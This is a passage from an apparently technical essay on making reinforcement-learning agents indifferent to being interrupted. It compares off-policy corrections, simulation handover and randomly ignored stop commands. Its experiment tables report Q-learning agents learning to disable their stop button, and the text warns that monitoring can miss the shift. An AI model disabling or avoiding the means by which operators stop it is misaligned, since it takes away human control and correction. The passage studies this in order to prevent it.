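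Density-ratio methods estimate the weight of a state-action pair as a whole:

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

The numerator of the density ratio is how often the agent's policy would visit the pair, with later visits discounted, and the denominator is how often the pair occurs in the data. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) explains how the DICE family of methods estimates this ratio without knowing either distribution. The visits to a pair under $\pi$ must equal those from the start of an episode plus those that arrive from earlier pairs, and the ratio is the only unknown in that identity. The method helps when many histories lead to the same state, because it can average over them. A single corridor has only one route, so the density ratio contains the same large product.

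For an agent that always enters, discounted weights give $w = 0.9$ and an estimate of exactly 0.81 for Enter. The discounted errors along a trip add up to the difference between the trip's return and the estimate for Enter, so making them sum to zero on average removes the approximation error at the start. But if the agent currently takes the detour every time, every state-action pair in the corridor gets a weight of zero because the policy never goes there, so the target policy has to include some exploration.

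The ratio also requires the data to cover every state-action pair that the policy would visit. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) sets the weight of missing pairs to zero by convention, which stops the learner from extrapolating. With this convention, only Forward in cell 1 affects $w$ at $p = 1$, so $w$ shrinks to 0 and the agent takes the detour.

Emphatic methods, introduced by Richard Sutton and colleagues in 2016, build up a weight during the episode:

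$$F_t = i(s_t) + \gamma\,\frac{\pi(a_{t-1}\mid s_{t-1})}{\mu(a_{t-1}\mid s_{t-1})}\,F_{t-1}$$

Here $i(s)$ is how much the designer cares about accuracy in state $s$. If $i(s)$ is 1 everywhere and the agent's policy always enters, the weights are 1 at the start, 1.9 in cell 1 and 2.71 in cell 2. Multiplying each weight by the ratio for the current action gives $w \approx 0.934$ and a value for Enter of 0.841, whatever $p$ is. The value for Enter is still a little too high, but the supervisor no longer affects it.

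The evidence for deep networks is less encouraging. *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling* points out that the stability theorem for emphatic weighting covers linear learners but not nonlinear networks. Che, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *AVG-DICE* that existing density-ratio estimators struggle to beat simpler baselines. One of the more accurate estimators still did worse than ordinary deep off-policy learning, which does not correct the state distribution.

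Che and colleagues propose a simpler estimator, which averages the discounted products of action ratios over all visits to a state and fits a network to the result. In their tests, it was at least as accurate as the best existing estimators and sometimes orders of magnitude more accurate, but its best settings varied with the discount factor. The tests involved estimating the value of a fixed policy from a fixed dataset. The problem is harder for an interrupted agent that is still learning, because the correct ratio changes with its policy.

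### Finishing the episode in simulation

A simulator can supply the data that the agent misses when the supervisor interrupts it. In *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017), pressing the stop button gives the operator control of the robot and connects the learning program to a simulator, where the program continues to choose actions and receive rewards as if nothing had happened.

In the corridor, every override in cell 2 then produces a simulated Forward with a reward of 1. Both cells contribute the same number of Forwards, no return contains an override, and even Sarsa estimates the value of Enter as 0.81. This repair is also the only one that works at $p = 1$. The table gives the value of Enter at $p = 0.9$ under each repair, with executed actions recorded throughout.

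| Repair | Full table, three-step targets | Shared number, one-step targets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records only | 0.081 | 0.450 |
| Cut traces | 0.81 | 0.450 |
| Weight $1/(1-p)$ on Forward in cell 2 | 0.081 | 0.818 |
| Cut traces and weights | 0.81 | 0.818 |
| Faithful simulation | 0.81 | 0.818 |

The simulator has to be accurate. If it gives a reward of $x$ instead of 1 for Forward in cell 2, the tabular value of Enter is $0.81(1 - p + px)$. At $p = 0.9$, a reward more than about 15% too low makes the agent take the detour. Riedl and Harrison warn of errors in both directions, since an agent could learn to seek interruptions if it finds the simulated task easier. A world model trained on the same interrupted data would have the same gap, so the simulator needs another source of knowledge, such as physics or data from a fenced test area.

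Handing control back to the agent is harder than taking it away, because the operator may have moved the robot far from its task and the agent would lose reward on the trip back. Riedl and Harrison therefore have a frozen copy of the policy drive the real robot while the original keeps learning in simulation. The two merge when the robot reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has observed.

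The test used tabular Q-learning in a small gridworld. The agent gained 10 points for each step in one cell and lost 1 point for each step in any other. A simulated person sometimes pressed a button, after which the agent was dragged away from the 10-point cell. The agent could disable the button by going to it. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

| Condition | Reward per trial | Disables the button |
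|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training, ordinary button | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation, delayed handover | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation, immediate handover | 9,758 | No |

In the third row, Q-learning disabled the button, which looks like a counterexample to the tabular theorem. This probably happened because the dragging reached the learner as something the environment did rather than as a series of executed actions. In the fourth row, the reward includes what the agent earned in simulation. The real robot spent 263 steps away from the rewarded cell, so it would have earned about 7,100 based on its actual position.

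Riedl and Harrison don't prove that the method always works, and they didn't test it with approximated Q-values. A network that can distinguish simulated images from real ones might learn separate values for the two, and then the data for the real cell would be missing again. They also assume that the agent can't inspect or change the code that switches its inputs.

### Larger networks

A larger network addresses the assumption that each state-action pair has its own table entry. Suppose Forward has a different unit feature vector in each of the two cells, and the vectors are nearly identical, with a dot product of 0.99. Two weights can then represent both values exactly, and one-step Q-learning converges to 0.81 for Enter at every $p$ below 1.

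But learning to separate the two cells can take a very long time. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.1, the average update raises the value of Enter above the detour's 0.7 after about 20 passes through the corridor without a supervisor. At $p = 0.99$ it takes about 11,000 passes, and after the first 1,000 the value is only 0.18. The learner at first behaves almost as if the two cells shared a single value, then slowly separates them. A network could therefore have enough capacity for indifference and still avoid the corridor when training stops. Van Hasselt and colleagues' finding that larger networks soft-diverged more often is another reason not to rely on size alone.

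### Ignoring some interruptions

Withholding some interruptions at random addresses the requirement that every action keep happening. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the agent obeys a stop command with probability $\theta$ below 1. If a supervisor always wants to stop the agent in cell 2, cut traces and weights cannot work when the agent always obeys, but they can when $\theta = 0.9$, because the probability of interruption there falls to $p = 0.9$.

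The scheme is less safe because the stop button sometimes doesn't work. It also draws a new random number at every step, so a long stop is less reliable than a short one. With $\theta = 0.99$, the agent stays stopped for 100 consecutive steps only 37% of the time. Drawing once per stop would avoid this, but the agent would occasionally ignore the whole stop.

Every uninterrupted Forward in cell 2 is an ignored command, and at the learning rate used earlier, the table entry needs 44 of them. Changing $\theta$ doesn't reduce that number, and a higher $\theta$ only spreads the ignored commands over a longer period. If each one carries a 1% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 36%.

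An operator might prefer to withhold interruptions only when they see no hazards. This is safer, but it biases the learned value upwards if the operator can see hazards that the agent can't. Riedl and Harrison also object that designers have to find the schedule for raising $\theta$ by experiment, which is true at least of the schedule's constants.

Orseau and Armstrong mention a simpler option for agents that don't need to keep learning: train first, then add the stop button to the finished policy. In Riedl and Harrison's second row, the agent trained this way lost more than 40% of its reward to interruptions but never disabled the button, because it had stopped learning from them. This approach needs somewhere safe to train without interruptions, and the agent can't adapt if its surroundings change.

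### Is an approximate guarantee worth having?

Langlois and Everitt write that developers can prevent agents from learning to circumvent interruptions by choosing the right algorithm. A sceptic could reply that, for a deep network, this means meeting a long list of conditions. The log must record the executed actions and their true probabilities, returns must stop at overrides, and the rare passes need large weights or a good simulator. Some mistakes, such as logging the policy's own probabilities, cause no visible error. On this view, a guarantee that needs so much care is weak protection against an agent that avoids its supervisor.

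The reply is that the remaining dependence on interruptions is a quantity that developers can measure, for instance with paired runs, and keep within bounds. An agent with a slight bias still behaves correctly if the bias is smaller than the difference between its options. In terms of the measure $K$ introduced earlier, the agent keeps entering the corridor as long as

$$0.81\,p\,K(p) < Q_0 - 0.7$$

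For the learner with one shared number, $Q_0$ stays at 0.818 up to $p = 0.65$. Its developers could add weights before interruptions become that frequent, or treat the limit as a warning.

But a test at moderate interruption rates is weak evidence about heavy supervision, because $K$ for that learner rises from 0.17 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.92 at $p = 0.99$. A bound has to come from tests at the rates the supervisor will use. Asking the supervisor to interrupt less often would keep the bound but defeat the purpose of indifference.

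Riedl and Harrison's test of immediate handover gives evidence both for and against relying on monitoring. In the original layout, the agent never disabled the button in 10,000 trials with 50 presses each. When they moved the button by one cell and raised the reward elsewhere from −1 to 0, the agent disabled it every time. Anyone who had watched only for disabled buttons would have approved the method after the first layout. But the agent's rewards in that layout were already a warning, since it earned 209 points less per trial than it did without interruptions, and delayed handover caused no such loss. Monitoring can therefore catch a bias before it changes behaviour if developers track learned values and rewards as well as the agent's choices. It works less well for actions like disabling a button, because a single change of preference may remove the operator's chance to correct the agent,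 so the means of stopping the agent shouldn't depend on its indifference.
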